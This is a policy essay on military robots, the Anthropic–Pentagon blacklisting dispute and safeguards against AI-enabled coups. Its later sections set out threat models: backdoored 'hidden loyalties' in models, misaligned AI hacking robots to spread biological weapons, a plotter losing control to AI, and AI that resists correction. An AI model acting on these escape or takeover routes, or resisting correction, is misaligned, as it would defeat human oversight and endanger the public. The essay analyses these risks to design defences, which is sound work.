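The practical problem is reliability. Katsas, quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail. Commanders would also have to plan around each supplier's rules. If ten suppliers each prohibited one lawful use, an operation that combined their products might break a rule that none of the officers had heard of. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s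 Ruling*, Thayer (2026) of the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but an essential supplier creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

The best evidence that Anthropic wanted something like a veto is a court declaration by Michael. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to a restriction. He was describing his opponent's position in a lawsuit, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic sought any operational role beyond its usage policy. But if Michael's account is accurate, an officer under attack might have had to wait for a company employee to decide.

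Sharon Swingle, a government lawyer, also told the D.C. Circuit that Anthropic might add restrictions later, citing a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The department also feared that the company might secretly train its own moral views into a future model. This resembles the hidden loyalties that Davidson and colleagues warn about, and an army is right to take it seriously. However, Anthropic argued about its limits openly, and an "any lawful use" clause would not prevent hidden loyalties, because a developer that had one would still sign.

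### The argument for letting suppliers refuse

If robots replace most of the soldiers who could refuse an unlawful order, the companies that write the robots' software will be among the few left who can. A contract that allows every use the government considers lawful takes away the companies' ability to refuse. On this view, a company does not need to be wise or elected to refuse, just as a soldier does not need to be either to refuse to fire on a crowd.

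Developers also know their products' weaknesses. An official may read that a model identifies targets correctly in 98% of tests, while its developer knows that the tests included no smoke, snow or crowds. Engineers in other fields limit how their products may be used because they know where those products fail. A company that stayed silent about a known danger would deserve blame if someone were harmed.

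The government keeps its authority over the armed forces when a developer refuses to sell to it. Anthropic's lawyer Kelly Dunbar told the D.C. Circuit that a government that does not trust a model can decide not to do business with its maker, and Lin treated the department's freedom to choose its supplier as undisputed. The Pentagon could therefore have ended the dispute by buying from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Switching would have taken some time, and the replacement might have been worse.

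The severity of the punishment affects other companies. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and that more than a hundred business customers had contacted it because they were worried about being associated with it. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Urge Trump to Drop Anthropic Supply-Chain Risk Label* (2026) reports that industry groups whose members include Google and Apple asked Trump to reconsider. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the majority's reading "presumptively reaches every government contractor", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. A company that saw this happen would hesitate to refuse a president anything, including help with an illegal order.

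Yet Anthropic's restrictions would have done little to stop such an order. They were promises in a contract, and a president ready to break the constitution would also break a contract, probably without Anthropic finding out. A refusal trained into the model would be harder to ignore, but the D.C. Circuit called this kind of training manipulation. If the ruling stands, a future defence secretary could use the same reasoning to exclude a robot maker whose machines decline unlawful orders, as long as he could also justify the exclusion on national security grounds.

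### Two hypothetical orders

Suppose an enemy invades an American ally with thousands of armoured vehicles and jams every radio link. A US general wants to launch 500 drones that will find and attack tanks with no operator watching. The order is lawful, because US policy permits autonomous weapons after senior review and no treaty bans them. If the software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank in 1% of attacks, the drones will hit about five civilian vehicles, or about 50 if smoke and jamming raise the error rate to 10%.

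The general and the civilians above her should make this decision. They know what may happen if the invasion succeeds, and they will answer for the deaths on either side. The developer may know better than they do whether the error rate is closer to 1% or 10%, so it should tell them. It can reasonably refuse beforehand to supply software for this purpose, but it has a much weaker case for withdrawing after the drones have become part of a war plan. Anthropic's written restrictions gave the Pentagon plenty of warning, but approval by telephone, as Michael described it, would not.

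Suppose a president who has lost an election declares an emergency. He orders the armed forces to use AI to identify protest organisers from their phone and purchase records and to follow them with armed drones. His lawyers say the order is lawful, most others disagree, and no court has ruled. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the officials who want to carry out the order are also the first to decide whether it is legal. A court may overrule them later, but a seizure of power can succeed in days, and Anthropic waited more than six months for the D.C. Circuit's decision.

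A supplier's refusal might delay the president, but only if he can't find another supplier. Suppose four developers could do the work and each has an independent 30% chance of refusing. The chance that all four refuse is 0.3⁴, or less than 1%, so the president would almost certainly find a willing developer. If only one developer's AI were good enough, he would face a 30% chance of refusal. A supplier is therefore most useful as a check when it has no competitors, which is also when its veto over a legitimate government would be most dangerous.

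A developer's refusal to provide AI can also help the wrong side. If a general attempted a coup, the president might need the same AI to locate the rebel units, and both would claim to be acting lawfully. If the developer cut off both sides, the elected government could lose a tool it relied on during the coup. To avoid this, the developer would have to judge quickly which side was legitimate, and a company is not well placed to do that.

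### What legislation could settle

Congress could decide much of this by specifying in law when a person must approve an attack and what the government may do with AI and data about Americans. Elected representatives would then set the limits, which is what opponents of a company veto want. "Any lawful use" would also become a safer promise, because the law would prohibit more of the uses that worried Anthropic.

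Congress could also clear up the dispute over supply chains. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the D.C. Circuit relied on a dictionary where Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. An amendment could exempt limits that a supplier discloses before signing a contract, while still covering hidden changes and sabotage. The Pentagon would remain free to reject a supplier whose terms it disliked, and could require suppliers under contract not to add restrictions or withdraw service during an operation. These rules would give commanders the predictability they ask for and let developers refuse without risking being blacklisted.

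Neither side would get everything it wanted. Congress might permit autonomous weapons that Anthropic still considered unreliable. The company could then decline to supply them but could not prevent their use. The Pentagon might have to give up a use of AI it considers valuable. New limits might also be hard to pass, since a president who objected could veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

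Legislation would help least when the legality of an order is disputed. A president's lawyers can interpret a new law as loosely as an old one, and if the programme is classified, the people who might sue may never learn of it. A clear statute would still make the order harder to defend to the officers and engineers asked to carry it out. They could cite a public rule, whereas Anthropic had only its own terms of service.

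## Which laws and safeguards could keep robot forces accountable?

Most rules on military robots govern how a weapon selects and attacks targets, and very few limit who may command it or how many machines one person may direct. A president could surround a legislature with robots that met every current US requirement for testing and human judgement. The laws that come closest to forbidding this cover the use of troops inside the country, and they give the president wide exceptions. Researchers have proposed safeguards on who commands the robots and how, but armed forces have adopted only parts of them.

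### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy is the current version of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer, take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins the second.

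An operator-supervised gun that defends a base against a sudden wave of missiles, for example, is exempt from these reviews as long as it fires at objects and not at people. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the reviews for an urgent military need.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its software, mission, surroundings or targets change substantially. As written, this rule would apply to an anti-tank robot that someone wanted to use against a crowd in Washington. But the reviewers all answer to the defence secretary and the president, and the president could replace any who refused to approve the change.

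The directive requires protection against tampering and hacking, technology that staff can audit, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These measures guard against people who have no right to control the robots, but they don't restrain a commander who has that right, because the directive sets no limit on how many machines one person may direct.

The White House memorandum's 90-day deadline for updating the directive passed on 3 September 2026, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version. In a June letter, Democratic senator Gallego (2026) doubted that 90 days was enough time for analysis. His first question was how the update would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American troops, which concerns malfunction rather than command.

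*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that the policy treat the whole chain of software from sensor to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Such software can direct many kinds of machine at once, so reviewing each drone separately may miss the software that gives one person power over all of them.

Other guidance anticipates less human involvement. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved targeting doctrine that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

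Pentagon staff don't always follow existing guidance. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published a survey of officials working on ten military AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps teach those principles had filled three of its ten posts. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some of those ten were at an early stage. But without monitoring after deployment, a change in whom a system obeys is likely to go unnoticed.

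Congress could turn the Pentagon's directive into a statute, which a defence secretary could not rewrite. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) would set legal requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules of its own, while the House committee's version would mainly require the Pentagon to update its directive. Final passage of the new rules was uncertain, according to Arms Control Today. Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee from January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). That should help his bill, though the president could veto it.

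### The UN talks

In November 2026 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to two more years of work towards an instrument that may not be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules but failed. The convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any member can block a proposal.

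Nearly 100 states wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Russia's objections about procedure also forced several formal meetings to be cancelled. China stands between the two groups. In a 2022 paper for the talks, it supported banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as combining several features, including that nobody can stop them after launch. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could accept this ban without giving up much.

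Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants a treaty. It had called for a negotiating mandate in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), and it described the result as watered down. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest.

Support in the UN General Assembly is broader. In 2025, 156 states backed a resolution urging the convention's members to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation", as Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported. In October 2026, 163 states supported a similar resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). These resolutions aren't binding, but they suggest that many states would join a treaty.

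Those states could negotiate a treaty outside the convention. States did this for landmines in 1997 and for cluster munitions in 2008, after talks under the convention had failed to produce a ban. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated this way might make such weapons less acceptable, but it probably wouldn't bind the states that build the most of them.

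Even a strong treaty would affect command of robot forces only indirectly. If a person had to approve every target, a plotter would need more operators, any of whom might refuse. If autonomous weapons could not target people, they would be less useful for controlling a crowd. Rules on traceability might also help investigators. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, some participants in early 2026 wanted to restore such rules to the draft. But a leader with a small staff of loyal operators could meet a requirement for human control and still use the robots against his own parliament.

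The treaty might not cover robots sent against demonstrators. Since an amendment in 2001, the convention has covered civil wars but not riots and similar disturbances, because they are not armed conflicts. The experts could write a wider scope into a new protocol.

### Using military robots at home

US law on domestic military deployment comes closest to regulating command, because it limits what presidents and officers may order, regardless of the weapon. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use any part of the armed forces to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. This would presumably cover an army's robots.

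The main exception is the Insurrection Act. It lets the president send troops at a state's request, or without the state's consent if he considers that rebellion or obstruction makes it impracticable to enforce federal law in the ordinary way. In *Martin v. Mott* (1827), a case about an earlier militia law, the Supreme Court held that the president alone decides whether such an emergency exists. Courts have more room to review what the troops do once they arrive.

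Court review of a deployment may come too late to stop a coup. President Trump sent National Guard troops and Marines to Los Angeles in June 2025 without using the Insurrection Act. Within days a federal judge ruled that his takeover of the Guard was unlawful, but an appeals court quickly paused the order. On 2 September the same judge ruled that the administration had broken the Posse Comitatus Act, and the appeals court paused that order too. In December the Supreme Court refused to let Trump deploy the Guard in Illinois while a lawsuit continued. Courts can rule against a deployment within days, but appeals can keep the troops in place for much longer than a coup would take.

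The Posse Comitatus Act also has gaps. It does not apply to Guard troops under a governor's command or to civilian agencies, so a president might avoid it by buying armed robots for a civilian agency. Prosecutors, who work for the executive branch, have hardly ever used the Act. The June memorandum requires national security agencies to respect the Constitution and civil liberties when they use AI, but it creates no right that anyone could enforce in court. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, dismisses such assurances as "lip service".

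Some older laws are worded as if armed forces consist only of people. A federal statute forbids officials to station "troops or armed men" at polling places. An Illinois law against private armies, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1886, applied to any "body of men". A court would probably treat a military robot like a soldier, but a company could argue that a warehouse full of armed machines is not a body of men. Legislatures could fix this by adding a few words about uncrewed weapons, which would not make the armed forces slower or less reliable.

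### Several keys for large operations

Armed forces could require several people to authorise any large robot operation. For example, the robots might accept an order only if three of five keyholders had digitally signed it. Each keyholder would have a secret code for producing signatures that the robots could verify but nobody else could forge.

The United States already has a similar rule for nuclear missiles. Two officers in a launch centre must act together, which protects the country against a rogue officer but not against a rogue president, who can order a launch alone. A rule for robots would have the same weakness if one leader could dismiss all the keyholders. Giving some keys to people outside the executive branch, such as leaders of both parties in Congress, would solve this but might conflict with the president's constitutional role as commander-in-chief.

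Requiring several signatures need not make an army slower. Suppose each of the five keyholders independently has a 90% chance of answering within ten minutes. A single commander would be available 90% of the time, at least three of the five 99% of the time, and all five only 59% of the time. But if a surprise attack on the leadership cut each person's chance of answering to 30%, a single commander would be available 30% of the time and at least three of the five only 16%. An army would want an exception for such emergencies, which a plotter would try to exploit.

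The rule also needs a definition of "large" that counts all the robots a commander sends to one area over several days. Otherwise, a commander could split an operation with 500 robots into ten orders for 50. Whoever issues the keys or updates the robots' software could remove the requirement, so different organisations should do those tasks.

### A limit on one person's command

Davidson and colleagues recommend that no one person direct enough military AI systems to carry out a coup. An army could limit how many robots each commander controls in each region and enforce the limit with separate networks and keys. The right limit would depend on how many soldiers and other robots could oppose the commander's robots. It would slow the army down somewhat in a war, because commanders who needed more robots would have to ask a colleague or superior for them.

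Such a limit works better against generals than against presidents. A president outranks all the regional commanders and could order each of them to act, though he would still need several of them to agree, as he does today. The National Guard is a partial precedent, since governors normally command it but the president can take it over for certain purposes.

The Pentagon is trying to bring its drone programmes together under the proposed Autonomous Warfare Command. It plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If Congress doesn't pass legislation for the command, the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has, according to the memo.

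There are good military reasons for a single command, as scattered programmes waste money and produce drones that can't work together. The risk is greater if the commander directs robots in operations as well as buying them and training their crews. The Senate committee's rival plan would give a similar command its own budget, career fields and authority over operational tests, according to National Law Review. If Congress creates the command by law, it could also forbid the commander to direct robots inside the United States.

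### Several suppliers and independent audits

The United States has partly adopted the proposal to buy military AI from several suppliers. The June memorandum criticises earlier dependence on single vendors and tells agencies to make it easier to bring in advanced models from multiple vendors, so that the armed forces stay supplied with good AI. Using several suppliers may also make it harder for one developer to build a hidden loyalty to itself into most of an army's robots, though it would not make it harder to do so in some of them.

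Using several suppliers requires more testing and training, and their systems may not work well together. Officials can abandon this policy simply by giving one company most of the contracts. Mergers could have the same effect without any official deciding on it.

Audits deal more directly with hidden loyalties. Experiments have shown that questioning a model may reveal very little, so Davidson and colleagues want auditors to also examine its internal workings, its training data and code, the history of changes to that code, and records of any AI that helped to develop it. If a company refused to let outsiders see everything, an internal team could do the full audit while outsiders did a more limited one. This compromise is weak when the suspect is the chief executive, who can dismiss the internal team.

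A developer can also make a loyalty harder to insert by dividing the work so that no single team controls every stage. One team might write the rules for how a model should behave, another turn them into training data, and a third train the model. The company could also take a digital fingerprint of the finished model, a short code calculated from all its parameters. Any later change to the model would produce a different code, so an army could check that its robots run exactly the version it approved. The fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty that the developer had inserted earlier.

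Since September 2026, the Pentagon has required people to review and approve any AI-written change to software functions that are critical to security or safety, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams must also record which models and important datasets they used to write or test the software. These records could help investigators trace a loyalty that passed from one generation of AI to the next, but someone would still have to look for it. The department's chief information officer approved the rules and could change them.

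Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that these measures slow development and can create legal risks for companies. Developers and officials under pressure are more likely to keep measures that are cheap and quick, which is a reason to find efficient ways to carry them out before a crisis.

### Records that outsiders can read

Robots and command software could record every order, with the time and the sender, in a log that commanders can't alter. A copy would go to someone outside the chain of command. Logging would hardly slow an operation, because nobody would have to approve the order first. The main drawback is that a spy who stole the log would learn a great deal about how the army fights. Jamming might also prevent robots from sending their records until they return.

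Logs are most useful for detecting a plan that takes months. A reviewer might notice that a general had repeatedly moved robots closer to the capital or tested how they responded to illegal orders. Davidson and colleagues point out that checking records afterwards is much less helpful if a single bad action could be catastrophic. They conclude that armed forces should not deploy AI systems until the systems are far harder to misuse than today's.

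An immediate warning would be more useful during a coup. Davidson and colleagues suggest that an AI system should alert independent people as soon as anyone asks it to help seize power. For example, ordering robots to enter the legislature might also send a message to its leaders, the courts and other military commands. False alarms could cause panic or reveal a legitimate rescue operation. A plotter would also try to cut the communications link first, so the robots would have to stop if they lost it.

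Who reviews the log matters as much as the log itself. Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the one at the Pentagon. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is better protected because it works for Congress, and only Congress can remove its head. But its audits usually take months, and it would need access to classified orders within hours to be of much use in a coup.

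### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most developed proposal for AI that refuses unlawful orders. It argues that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to the people they serve only within the limits of the law. The agents would refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law, even when ordered to. The paper contrasts them with "AI henchmen", which would break the law for their masters.

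O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers could train AI agents to follow a broad range of existing laws, because today's language models can already read and reason about ordinary legal texts. Lawyers once assumed that the laws would first have to be translated into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues would also place legal duties directly on the agents. A robot can't be imprisoned for obeying a criminal order, as a soldier can, so its compliance with the law has to come from its design.

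The proposal is mainly about agents that work on computers. A robot soldier would often have less time and information, and many of the orders that matter in a coup would be hard to classify as lawful or unlawful. American soldiers may normally presume that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. A robot that applied this standard would refuse to shoot an unarmed legislator, but it might still obey an order to close the legislature because of an alleged bomb threat.

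Emergency powers make the problem harder, because a president's declaration can change which orders are lawful. If he invokes the Insurrection Act on a false pretext, robots that interpret the law correctly might still help him until a court intervenes. Designers therefore have to decide what the robots should do while legality is in dispute. Obeying benefits the person in command, refusing might give invaders or rebels an opening, and waiting for a court favors the side that can act fastest.

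Software that can refuse orders would also make a robot force less reliable, because it would refuse some lawful ones. Suppose a force receives 10,000 orders in a year, ten of them unlawful, and its software refuses nine of the unlawful orders and 1% of the lawful ones, or about 100. Around 11 out of 12 refusals would then be mistakes, and commanders would soon demand an override. There would be fewer mistakes if the software checked only orders to use force inside the country. If there were 100 of these, including all ten unlawful ones, it would still refuse nine unlawful orders, but only about one lawful order.

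The best first step is a narrow rule for domestic orders to use robots against legislatures, courts, polling places and crowds. In disputed cases, the robots could hold their position until several keyholders approved the order. The rule would have little effect on foreign wars, where delay is most dangerous. A commander might try to evade it by sending false satellite signals to mislead the robots about where they were, so they would need other ways to recognise their location.

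A government could remove this safeguard faster than it could replace disobedient soldiers, because one software update can reach thousands of robots. A supplier that insisted on refusals might also be excluded, as the D.C. Circuit's decision on Anthropic suggests. The safeguard would be more secure if Congress wrote it into law and required 30 days' notice to members of both parties before any change took effect. A president could ignore that law too, but he would first have to persuade engineers to break it, and their work might alert others to his plans.

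### Safeguards and routes compared

In the table below, "yes" means a safeguard would make a route much harder to take, and "partly" means it would help only in some cases. Most entries are judgements about systems that nobody has built.

| Safeguard | One-person command | Secret loyalty | Cyberattack | Private force | In force anywhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes, in the United States |
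| UN instrument | Partly | No | No | No | No; states aim to write one by 2028 |
| Domestic-use law | Partly | No | No | No | Yes, in the United States, with wide exceptions |
| Weapons licences and bans on private armies | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, in the United States, though some wording assumes people |
| Several people authorise large operations | Yes, if one leader can't dismiss them | Partly | Partly | No | For US nuclear launch crews; no known rule for robots |
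| Limit on one person's command | Yes for generals, partly for presidents | No | Partly | No | No known rule |
| Several suppliers | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly, as US policy |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | No | Yes, with full access | No | No | No known requirement for military AI |
| Order logs for outside review | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly; US weapons must be auditable, but no known rule sends every order to outsiders |
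| Law-following AI | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No known military use |

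## How do robots change the wider risk that a few people capture powerful AI?

A small group could use AI to seize power without robots. It might use mostly software to weaken a country's courts and legislature, dominate the economy, or persuade enough voters. But many people could still refuse to work or fight, and robots matter most when the group wants to act without their cooperation. The danger also depends on how many people control the best AI. Central control makes it easier to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, but it also means that someone plotting to seize power has only one target to capture.

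### Routes to power without robots

An elected leader can remove the checks on his power one at a time, often legally. In 2004, allies of President Hugo Chávez of Venezuela enlarged the supreme court from 20 judges to 32 and filled the new seats with his supporters. AI could make this faster by replacing officials who might object. A tax inspector ordered to investigate every opposition donor can refuse, tell a journalist or work slowly, while an obedient AI system might finish overnight. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that checks are already weak in policing, intelligence and the armed forces, where governments have exclusive powers. AI companies are poorly placed to notice misuse there, because government contracts often forbid them to keep data.

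Economic dominance is a slower route. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, uses a simple model to show how a small lead might grow. If two economies grow at the same steady rate and one has a head start, the leader stays ahead by the same ratio. But if the growth rate rises, so that an economy's size at time *t* is e^(t²), and the leader is one unit of time ahead, the ratio is e^(2t+1). The leader starts out 2.7 times as large as the follower, and is 20 times as large after one unit of time and almost 150 times after two.

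The model assumes that the follower never catches up by copying the leader's technology, but real competitors often do. A leader could try to prevent that by buying up rare minerals and sites for power stations, filing patents on a huge scale, or influencing regulation while it is still ahead.

AI could also help a group win elections. The 2000 US presidential election was decided by 537 votes in Florida, so in a close contest even a slightly more persuasive campaign could change the result. Winning this way comes closer to a seizure of power if only one side has the best AI and uses its victory to weaken the courts and the press, but it isn't one if both sides have similar tools and the winner can lose the next election.

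All these routes are more dangerous when a small group has exclusive access to the most capable AI systems, because its opponents would then have worse advice, weaker cyber defences and less ability to find out what it was doing. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to build AGI might use sabotage, persuasion or force to stop others from developing superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost all mental work). It might then claim the resources of space for itself. The essay calls this speculative and adds that the project could choose to share its power, for example by publishing its models.

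### What robots add

In March 1920, soldiers who opposed the German republic occupied Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. The elected government fled and its supporters called a general strike. Trains stopped, the city lost its gas and electricity, many civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. He gave up after four days.

Kapp already had enough armed men to hold the government buildings, so armed robots would have helped him little. He needed people to do the country's work. A coup leader today might replace some of the clerks and bankers with AI software, but would still need machines to drive trains and repair power lines. For a group that expects a general strike, civilian robots could matter more than armed ones. Robots are still far from able to do most of this work.

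Armed robots matter more when a group needs to coerce people it has not persuaded. Venezuela's government could pack a court without using force, but when huge protests broke out against Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, in 2017, he relied on police and soldiers to suppress them, and those forces could have changed sides. Even a company that owned half the economy would have to pay its taxes, or accept a court order to break it up, as long as the state could enforce the law. An army of its own might let the company refuse, though building one in secret would be very difficult.

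Holding territory takes far more machines than capturing a building. The US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual cites 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants as a common minimum. By that ratio, holding Washington, with about 700,000 inhabitants, would take 14,000 soldiers or police, and holding the whole United States would take almost seven million. The ratio comes from experience with human troops. With robots, constant AI surveillance might lower the number, while the need for recharging and repairs would raise it. A group that depended on robots might therefore be able to hold a capital long before it could hold a country, and until then it would need the rest of the population to give in.

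Robots could also make a dictatorship last longer. Human supporters age, quarrel and change their minds. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a regime could much more easily make AI supporters permanently loyal. If AI also ran the police and the army, the regime's opponents could no longer hope for its guards to lose faith in it.

### Is access to the best AI narrowing?

Davidson and colleagues warn that company heads or officials could demand exclusive access to new AI capabilities "on security or productivity grounds" (quoted in *the coup that arrived early*). *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) adds two commercial reasons why a company might keep its best models to itself. A model that can do the work of AI researchers may be worth more inside the company than as a product. Releasing it would also let competitors use it and learn how far ahead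 the company was.

Companies have often used models internally well before releasing them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, and it held back Voice Engine, which imitates voices, from late 2022 until early 2024. These delays are weak evidence of a plan to hoard AI, since OpenAI used some of the time for safety work. But even an ordinary delay would matter more if AI sped up AI research. Stix and colleagues use an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient every year, and imagine that automated research raises this to nine times. A model kept internal for six months would then be three times as efficient as what the public had, compared with about 1.7 times at today's pace.

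Outsiders might not notice such a jump. They can see a company build data centres or order more chips, but better algorithms may not require either. Staff may also use internal versions of the AI that lack the safeguards customers get, including versions that comply with harmful requests. This gives a dishonest executive more capable AI and fewer obstacles to misusing it.

The forecast of narrowing access has not come true when measured by the number of leading developers, which has not yet fallen to one or two. In 2026 the Pentagon could choose among AI models from at least four American companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI), and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek publish models that anyone can download. Companies also have a strong reason to keep selling AI, because sales help pay for the next generation.

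However, access to some models has narrowed. In spring 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws by itself, was too dangerous for public release. It limited access to its own staff, a few customers and the partners in Project Glasswing, who included Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business and JPMorgan Chase. The partners could use Mythos to find and repair weaknesses before other developers' models caught up.

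*the coup that arrived early* argues that Glasswing was itself a form of exclusive access. It accepts that Anthropic had good reasons, but points out that Davidson and colleagues give no clear way to distinguish a responsible restriction from a dangerous concentration of power. Three useful signs are whether a competitor can use the same model, whether outsiders can check what the company's leaders do with it, and whether the restriction ends once defenders have repaired their systems. Google could use the model, so Anthropic's advantage was smaller than if only its own staff had access. Glasswing probably made a cyberattack on important systems less likely, but a private company still chose who could defend themselves first.

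### Capture by people and takeover by AI

Researchers concerned about AI catastrophe have focused mostly on misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend. AXRP introduced its interview with Davidson by saying that AI-enabled coups could be comparably important. In such a coup, the machines would do what the plotters want, whereas nobody would control them after a takeover by misaligned AI.

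A misaligned AI system and an ambitious executive could take many of the same steps to seize power. Both could exploit automated AI research, hide their aims from auditors, break into other computers and take control of robots. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes an AI system that hacks humanoid robots in warehouses and homes, then uses them to spread biological weapons. A person could hack the robots in the same way, though someone who wanted to rule would have less reason to kill the population.

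A plotter might also lose control of the AI that brought him to power. He would have to give it access to weapons, networks and money while hiding it from the people most likely to notice that it was misaligned. A coup could therefore be the first stage of an AI takeover.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a "capability-control gap", *G* = *C*(AI) − *C*(control), where *C*(AI) is what AI systems can do and *C*(control) is the ability of developers, governments and others to understand and restrain them. Neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the formula is only a way to organise the problem. It fits misaligned AI better than a coup, because if the plotter is the developer's chief executive, better control of the AI by the developer makes the plot easier.

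The table compares how some common measures would affect each danger.

| Measure | Capture by people | Takeover by misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Search models for hidden goals and loyalties | Helps | Helps |
| Limit and record how staff use the best models | Helps, if leaders can't switch it off | Helps |
| Train AI to obey its developer in everything | Makes capture easier | Helps, if the training works |
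| Train AI to refuse illegal orders | Helps | Could hurt, if the AI also resists correction |
| Keep models secret and closely guarded | Fewer people can notice misuse | Harder to steal, but fewer outsiders can find faults |
| Merge competing projects | Makes capture easier | May help by reducing the pressure to rush |

The conflict over obedience is the hardest to resolve. A developer that fears misaligned AI wants the power to stop and retrain it, even when it objects. But a plotter with the same power could retrain an AI that had refused to help him. Developers could reduce the conflict by training AI to refuse illegal orders without resisting shutdown, and by requiring several independent people to approve any retraining. These measures would let an honest team correct a faulty system without letting a chief executive secretly remove its objections.

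Stix and colleagues recommend several measures that help against both dangers. Companies would test models for hidden aims before using them internally, give staff different levels of access according to their needs, set up an oversight board, and tell selected government agencies what their internal models can do. The last measure relies on a trustworthy government, because a president who was plotting to seize power would learn from these reports which company to take over.

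### One project or many?

Hendrycks and colleagues reject the idea of a state monopoly on advanced AI. A US congressional commission had suggested a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. As they describe it, the government would send AI chips to a guarded desert site, where leading researchers would try to build superintelligence before China did. They object that satellites could easily see the site and that China would have strong reasons to sabotage it, because it would fear both American dominance and an American loss of control over the AI.

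They expect the major powers to deter one another instead. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals could sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, bomb its data centres. This might discourage a government from seeking world domination, but it would do much less to prevent a coup at home. A president could use the threat of sabotage to justify more secrecy and emergency powers. Deterrence also works only if rivals notice a dangerous project in time, which is hard if progress comes from better algorithms inside an ordinary data centre.

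Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single Western project with several. A single project would face less pressure to rush ahead of Western competitors, and the government could concentrate on protecting one target. But there would be no rival experts to expose misconduct, and the project would have less reason to offer the best AI to everyone else. It would probably also work very closely with the president. Its founders could promise audits and wide access, but without competitors the project could later break those promises. Forethought tentatively concludes that a single project would do more harm than good, but stresses its uncertainty. Even *ai centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided case against centralisation, concedes that several projects may find it harder to agree on high safety standards.

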